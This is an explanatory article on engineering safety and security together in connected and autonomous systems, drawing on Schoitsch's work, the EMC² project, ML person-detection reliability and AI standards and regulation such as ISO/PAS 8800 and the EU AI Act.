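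Schoitsch considered the most demanding case to be mixed traffic, where autonomous and ordinary vehicles share the road. City streets are used by cyclists and pedestrians who have not agreed to share them with autonomous vehicles, whereas railways, aircraft and factories have trained operators or controlled surroundings.

He also wrote that with fully autonomous cars, insurance and liability "may" pass from the driver to the manufacturer and the driver's licence may become a vehicle licence, but he gave no date for these changes.

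By December 2026, some laws had shifted part of the responsibility for automated driving from drivers to companies. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which the government planned to bring fully into force in 2027, protects the person in the driving seat from prosecution for how an authorised car drives itself and makes a company answerable for the car's behaviour. But under a 2018 British law, the car's insurer compensates the victim and can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer. Germany's 2021 law on driverless operation also kept the registered keeper liable. The European Union's new product liability directive, which applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, expressly covers software, but victims still generally have to prove that the product was defective.

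So the forecast was right about the direction, but manufacturers have joined the existing motor insurance system without replacing it. The part about licences has been less accurate. Britain will authorise vehicles to drive themselves, but a person who may have to take over still needs a driving licence. The forecast fits driverless taxis best, since they have no driver to blame. Even there, the company responsible may not be the carmaker. Waymo, for instance, runs its taxi service with its own driving system in cars that other companies build, whereas Schoitsch had expected carmakers themselves to move from selling cars to managing fleets.

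### Farms, homes, cities and ethics

After 2017 the themes moved further from the working group's original subject. Boschetti and Schoitsch introduced the theme on farming, a subject they called unfamiliar to many technology professionals, and described smart systems as taking over tasks and "maybe one day, control of our lives". In the 2021 theme, on cities, Schoitsch and Mylonas described a project that used strawberry plants across Spain to monitor air quality, and another in Graz that measured traffic with existing telephone cables. Only four of the 20 articles were grouped under security and privacy, and the introduction hardly mentioned safety.

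The 2019 theme, on everyday connected devices, was closer to the old concerns. Hälker-Küsters and Schoitsch quoted a market forecast that by 2025 each person would interact with smart devices several thousand times a day. They warned that self-learning systems may behave unpredictably, and that standards and certification would have to adapt. This warning contrasted sharply with the "fascinating new services" of Schoitsch's 2003 list, which the working group had already toned down to "useful new services" when it described itself in the 2008 issue.

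The 2022 theme was ethics in software design. Kapitsaki and Schoitsch reported that European research projects increasingly had to consider ethical and social effects, and that some appointed an ethical advisor. Schoitsch had been the advisor for at least four projects, including one on testing autonomous driving. The articles covered the fairness of face recognition, manipulative website designs and the energy that software uses. The introduction also listed principles from guidelines by UNESCO and the engineering association IEEE, with "safety & security" as a single entry. In the 2015 issue, Schoitsch and four co-authors had given five reasons why engineers still treated safety and security separately.

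## Why safety and security are hard to engineer together, and what AI adds

Schoitsch's co-authors on the 2015 article were Christoph Schmittner, also of AIT, and Tiago Amorim, Daniel Schneider and Viet Yen Nguyen of Fraunhofer IESE, a German software engineering institute. Amorim, Schneider and colleagues began by noting that every relevant safety standard rests on the assumption that engineers developing a system fully understand how people will use it. This is close to true for the antilock brakes of an unconnected car, because the supplier knows which sensors the controller will read and nobody will connect it to anything else later.

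The assumption fails for connected systems, as Heegaard and Schoitsch also argued in their introduction to the same issue. Attackers can reach these systems too, so a security hole can become a fatal fault. Amorim and colleagues wrote that engineers had no established method, let alone a standard, for handling safety and security together. Safety engineering had developed around embedded systems and security engineering around information systems, and the two conflicted on five points.

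### The five conflicts

Safety engineers can count on the user's help. They plan for honest mistakes, and ISO 26262 rates a hazard lower if an ordinary driver could keep control. Security engineers, however, have to treat the user as a possible attacker. In the 2018 conference paper *Smart Systems Everywhere*, Schoitsch cited a British study's warning that a driverless car will stop for anyone who steps in front of it. This protects pedestrians, but it also makes the passengers easy to rob, because the car will stop for a robber when a human driver might keep going.

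Safety and security can sometimes be reconciled. Schoitsch also described a hotel in the Austrian Alps where ransomware blocked the electronic room locks and the owner paid $1,200. Guests could not get into their rooms, but anyone inside could get out, because fire safety requires the doors to open from the inside without a key.

Measuring risk is another source of conflict. Engineers can estimate from past failures how often a part will break, but Amorim and colleagues considered it impossible to meaningfully measure the likelihood of an attack, partly because an attacker's motives can change.

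A made-up fleet of a million cars, each driven 400 hours a year, illustrates the difference. At level D, the strictest in ISO 26262, the target for dangerous random hardware failures is at most 10 FIT, according to the chip maker Texas Instruments (2020). Microchip, another chip maker, defines one FIT as one failure per billion hours, so the target is 10⁻⁸ per hour. The fleet's expected number of failures in a year is then

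1,000,000 × 400 × 10⁻⁸ = 4.

These four failures would normally happen in different cars at different times. The number is also an average, because the newer edition of the standard sets the target over the system's whole operating life, as *Calculating Probability Metric for Random Hardware Failures (PMHF)* (2018) explains. A fleet of old cars could have more failures in a particular year.

The calculation doesn't cover a security hole in software that all the cars run. Rajaram (2020), writing for Texas Instruments, notes that the standards exclude systematic failures from the calculation, and a software flaw is systematic. The hole may cause no harm for years, but an attacker who finds it can use it on every connected car the same afternoon. In July 2015, the month the article appeared, two American researchers showed that they could interfere with a Jeep on a motorway through its entertainment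 system, and the manufacturer recalled 1.4 million vehicles.

The two fields also differ on how much effort to spend. Amorim and colleagues called safety "always non-negotiable", meaning that engineers must reduce an unacceptable risk and give convincing evidence that they have. Security has traditionally been a business decision, particularly in information systems, where a company can compare the cost of protection with the money it might lose.

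Ideally, nobody alters a safe system after its release, but its security gets worse over time anyway, because attackers develop new techniques and faster computers weaken old encryption. Amorim and colleagues warned that a system might need a security update the day after it goes into production.

The manufacturer might close the security hole in the fleet by having each brake controller check a cryptographic signature on every message, but each check takes time. The safety case, the documented argument that the car is safe, includes evidence that the controller always responds quickly enough, but that evidence is about the old program. Until engineers repeat the analysis, the manufacturer has to either leave the hole open or install brake software that hasn't been shown to respond in time.

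The last conflict is over widely used off-the-shelf components. Safety engineers like them because a long record of use reveals their design flaws and failure rates. But attackers can often study the same components, and can exploit a vulnerability in one wherever that component is installed.

### The remedies in EMC²

Amorim and colleagues worked on these problems in EMC², a European research project. For the development stage, they compared the safety case under ISO 26262 with the "security target" under the Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating the security of IT products. The two documents have a good deal in common, since the safety case is based on an analysis of hazards in different driving situations and the security target on a description of threats. Both can also depend on assumptions about the part's surroundings, which somebody has to check once the part is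 in a car.

A tool called WEFACT was meant to support the joint work. Doing the analyses together helps engineers identify requirements early enough to design for them. For example, if the security engineers ask for signed messages at the start, the safety engineers can specify a processor fast enough to check them.

That does not help with systems that connect for the first time on the road. For these, EMC² studied modular conditional certificates, or ConSerts. Each system carries a machine-readable statement of what it guarantees and under what conditions, and software combines the statements when the systems connect. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a truck may follow another at 15 metres and 90 km/h if the leader reports braking within 0.1 seconds. If the leader can guarantee only 0.3 seconds, the follower could travel 5 metres further before receiving the report. The software would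 detect the mismatch and increase the gap.

This is a sensible way to approve combinations that no assessor has seen, but engineers still have to foresee the relevant conditions during development, such as ice on the leader's brakes, because the certificates won't cover any they miss. Security is harder still, because a hijacked truck could present a valid certificate and then send false reports. The article described the aims of a project still in progress and gave no trial results.

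### How the argument has held up

Safety engineers also weigh costs, so the claim about effort was too strong. British law requires employers to reduce risks "so far as is reasonably practicable", which allows them to stop when a further measure would cost grossly more than the risk justifies. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (2025), from the University of York's Centre for Assuring Autonomy, counts proportionality to risk among the long-established norms of safety assurance. Amorim and colleagues' definition of safety as the absence of unacceptable risks is consistent with this. A difference remains, because a company that skimps on brakes risks other people's lives.

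The article also overrates bought-in components, because a good record in one setting may not carry over to another. The navigation software that destroyed Ariane 5 had worked on Ariane 4, which had a different flight path. This example weakens the claim that such components have an advantage for safety, though it supports the article's main point about context.

The conflict over measurement is partly between hardware and software, since safety engineers have no reliable failure rate for programming mistakes either. Security engineers have since found a partial substitute for a failure rate in ISO/SAE 21434, the 2021 standard on cybersecurity in road vehicles, which lets them rate how feasible an attack is from the time, skill, knowledge and equipment it needs. These ratings help them decide which vulnerabilities to fix first, but don't give a frequency to compare with 10⁻⁸ per hour.

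The biggest change since 2015 is in the rules on updates. Two United Nations regulations, adopted in 2020, have applied to all new cars in the European Union since July 2024. Regulation 155 requires manufacturers to manage cybersecurity throughout a vehicle's life and watch for new attacks. Regulation 156 requires them to check whether an update affects anything the authorities have approved before they send it out. Reopening the safety evidence is now a routine duty, but it still takes work. In Fraunhofer's *Interview with Dr. Thomas Wiltschko*, the Mercedes-Benz safety manager said that rapid development required efficient validation and release processes to support continuous updates.

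Vehicle engineers now have separate standards for safety and security. ISO 26262, the safety standard, has included some guidance on coordinating with cybersecurity since 2018. *Holistic safety approach and reliability simulation for ADAS/AD systems* (ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle Technology Expo, 2025) reports that a research project was presenting a way to combine ISO 26262 with ISO/SAE 21434 and ISO 21448. ISO 21448 deals with functions that cause harm although nothing has broken, a danger that is central to AI.

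### Schoitsch on AI

In the 2018 paper, Schoitsch wrote that autonomous systems have a property new to information technology. They make decisions using methods such as neural networks, and engineers cannot predict, or have difficulty proving, how dependable those decisions will be. Schoitsch considered this a major obstacle to full autonomy. He wrote that existing standards and certification procedures did not fit and that people would have to "re-think" them.

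One of his examples was the driver's ability to keep control, a factor in ISO 26262 ratings that he considered no longer meaningful for automated vehicles. This applies most strongly to a car with no driver, where every hazard once rated lower because people could cope with it has to be rated higher. Cars that only assist a driver still need this factor.

Schoitsch also reported an idea from the semiconductor industry to validate a trained neural network and then build it permanently into a chip, like a reflex in an animal. This would give safety engineers the unchanging system they prefer, but the 2015 argument about time would count against it, because nobody could patch the network.

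Much of the paper is about ethics and politics. Schoitsch listed three ways to decide what a car should do when every option harms someone: imitate average human behaviour, set priorities for whom to protect, or make the programmer liable. He thought each had drawbacks and did not choose one. He quoted the German ethics commission on automated driving, which said in 2017 that licensing automated driving systems was justifiable only if they were expected to cause less harm than human drivers. He also warned that politicians sometimes use threats to safety and security to justify more surveillance.

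Schoitsch returned to the subject in two invited talks on standards, *AI in Automotive Standardization* in December 2021 and *High Noon in AI Standardization* in March 2023. In their call for DECSoS 2026, he and Skavhaug asked for papers on functional safety in systems with AI-based elements, and on people and machines working as teams. They still listed safety and security co-engineering as a topic, eleven years after the article with Amorim.

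### What learned components change

Three of the ten papers listed for the workshop in the SAFECOMP programme mention AI or machine learning in their titles. Jeanne Pulvermüller, Tobias Polly and Patrik Feth wrote about assessing the performance of machine-learned person detection as a safety function. Abdelkader Shaaban, Sebastian Chlup and Schmittner wrote about attacks on AI, and Calum Imrie and seven co-authors wrote about AI at sea.

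*Dependable Person Detection using AI in Industrial Environments* (Kurzidem, Matic-Flierl and colleagues, 2026) describes work at another Fraunhofer institute on a robot arm that shares a factory floor with workers and driverless carts. The arm must stop when a person comes near, but it can keep working when a cart does.

The difficulty begins with the specification. Engineers can specify how fast a brake controller must respond, but they cannot define exactly what a person looks like to a camera. Machine learning is useful because it does not need such a definition, and Kurzidem and colleagues concluded that the training data in effect become the specification. If nobody in the data wears a fire protection suit, the specification has a gap that reviewers cannot find by reading the program. The team therefore also described the operational design domain, the conditions in which the system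 is supposed to work, including a maximum walking speed of 1.6 metres per second.

They then tested publicly available detection software on 2,520 images with 7,532 marked people. It missed 1,897 of them, or about 25%. The test was deliberately hard, with people partly hidden or completely covered, but that result is still far from meeting the safety requirement of fewer than one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours.

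The team's proposed solution was to combine nine images in a row. If each has a 0.2518 chance of missing the person, and the misses are independent, the chance of missing the person in all nine is

0.2518⁹ ≈ 0.000004,

which is below 0.00001. There is a problem with the units, since 0.000004 is a chance per group of nine images and the requirement is a rate per hour. The comparison works if someone approaches the robot about once an hour. If someone is there all the time and the camera takes ten images a second, an hour contains 4,000 groups, and the expected number of complete misses is about 0.016, some 1,600 times the limit. Combining fifteen images would fix this, but that takes 1.5 seconds, in which a person walking at the maximum speed covers 2.4 metres.

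The lack of independence between images is the more serious problem, as Kurzidem and colleagues recognised. If the software misses a worker who is crouching to tie a shoe, it will probably miss the worker in the next image for the same reason. If one visit in a thousand involves a posture the software never recognises, the chance of a miss cannot fall below one in a thousand, however many images the engineers combine. Three copies of one brake program have the same weakness.

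The team's other defence, a conventional motion detector, was more promising because it does not need to recognise a person and so tends to fail for different reasons. But both systems might miss a worker who crouches and keeps still.

Good test results also apply only to the conditions of the test. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026) addresses this for software that recognises objects in laser scanner data. It sets a limit on the average share of wrong detections among those the system accepts, and uses a statistical test to decide whether a target met under one condition is also met under another. A result from dry roads, for instance, should not count as evidence for heavy rain without such a check. The test lets engineers check the assumption about known context one condition at a time.

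### Attacks on learned components

An attacker can exploit the same gaps in the training data. If a detector overlooks people in unusual clothing, a burglar can wear that clothing to avoid detection. The European Union's AI Act nevertheless deals with accidental failures and deliberate attacks separately. Article 15(4) requires high-risk AI systems to cope with errors and faults, and Article 15(5) requires them to resist attempts by outsiders to change their behaviour. The attacks it names include corrupting the training data and designing inputs that make the system err. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identified legal shortcomings in these provisions.

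Shaaban, Chlup and Schmittner's paper was about turning Article 15(5) into rules that a computer can apply. It used ThreatGet, a tool that analyses threats automatically with a catalogue maintained by AIT, and MITRE ATLAS, a public database of attacks on AI and defences against them. *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026), by a different team, shows how rules of this kind can work. ATLAS links each attack technique to the defences that counter it. The software scores the evidence for each defence in a system, and weak scores raise the attack's feasibility rating. It assesses the possible harm separately. Engineers can regenerate the rules when ATLAS changes.

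Automation makes the analysis repeatable, which matters if every update requires a new one. But the rules can cover only attacks that someone has already catalogued, and a feasibility score still doesn't measure how often an attack will occur.

Article 15 of the AI Act does not apply directly to cars, because the Act leaves them to their own approval law. For most other high-risk uses, the Act originally set a starting date of August 2026, or August 2027 for AI in many regulated products. The European Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone both dates.

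### Standards for AI in safety functions

Carmakers have the most detailed guidance. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, describes a cycle of setting requirements, collecting data, training, testing and correcting, which engineers repeat until they have enough evidence for a safety argument. Kurzidem and colleagues used this cycle for their factory robot because they found no comparable standard for industrial machines. In June 2026, ELISA, a project on using Linux in safety-critical systems, listed several other documents in *Facilitated feedback and discussion and comparison of markets views*, and other industries had their own.

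| Document | Subject | State in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | AI and functional safety in general | Published in 2024, as guidance without binding requirements |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | AI in road vehicles | Published in 2024 |
| ISO/IEC TS 22440 | AI and functional safety in general | Still a draft in June |
| ED-324 / ARP6983 | AI in aviation | Publication planned for the end of the year |
| IMO code | Autonomous ships | Released in 2026 |

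A code doesn't settle how to prove that a machine is safe. *Risk-Informed Path Planning* (2026) lists uncertainty about how to demonstrate safety as one obstacle to autonomous ships. It also cites a European figure that 54.2% of the marine accidents and incidents investigated between 2015 and 2024 involved at least one human action. This figure is a reason to automate, but it doesn't count the accidents that crews prevented.

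Approval also has to continue after a ship goes into service. IRClass (2026), an Indian organisation that certifies ships, requires a new assessment when an AI system is significantly updated, is used in new operating conditions or starts to perform differently. Operators must also be able to restore an earlier, validated version. This helps when an update makes the system less safe, but it also reopens any security hole the update had closed.

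General-purpose AI models fit the old assumption worst, because their developers do not build them for a particular use. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2025), in *What's Your Context*, noted that such models were already entering safety-critical systems, for example to explain a self-driving car's decisions as it drives. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* proposes assessing a model separately for each intended use, by analogy with aviation, where authorities approve a particular aircraft design rather than a generic vehicle.
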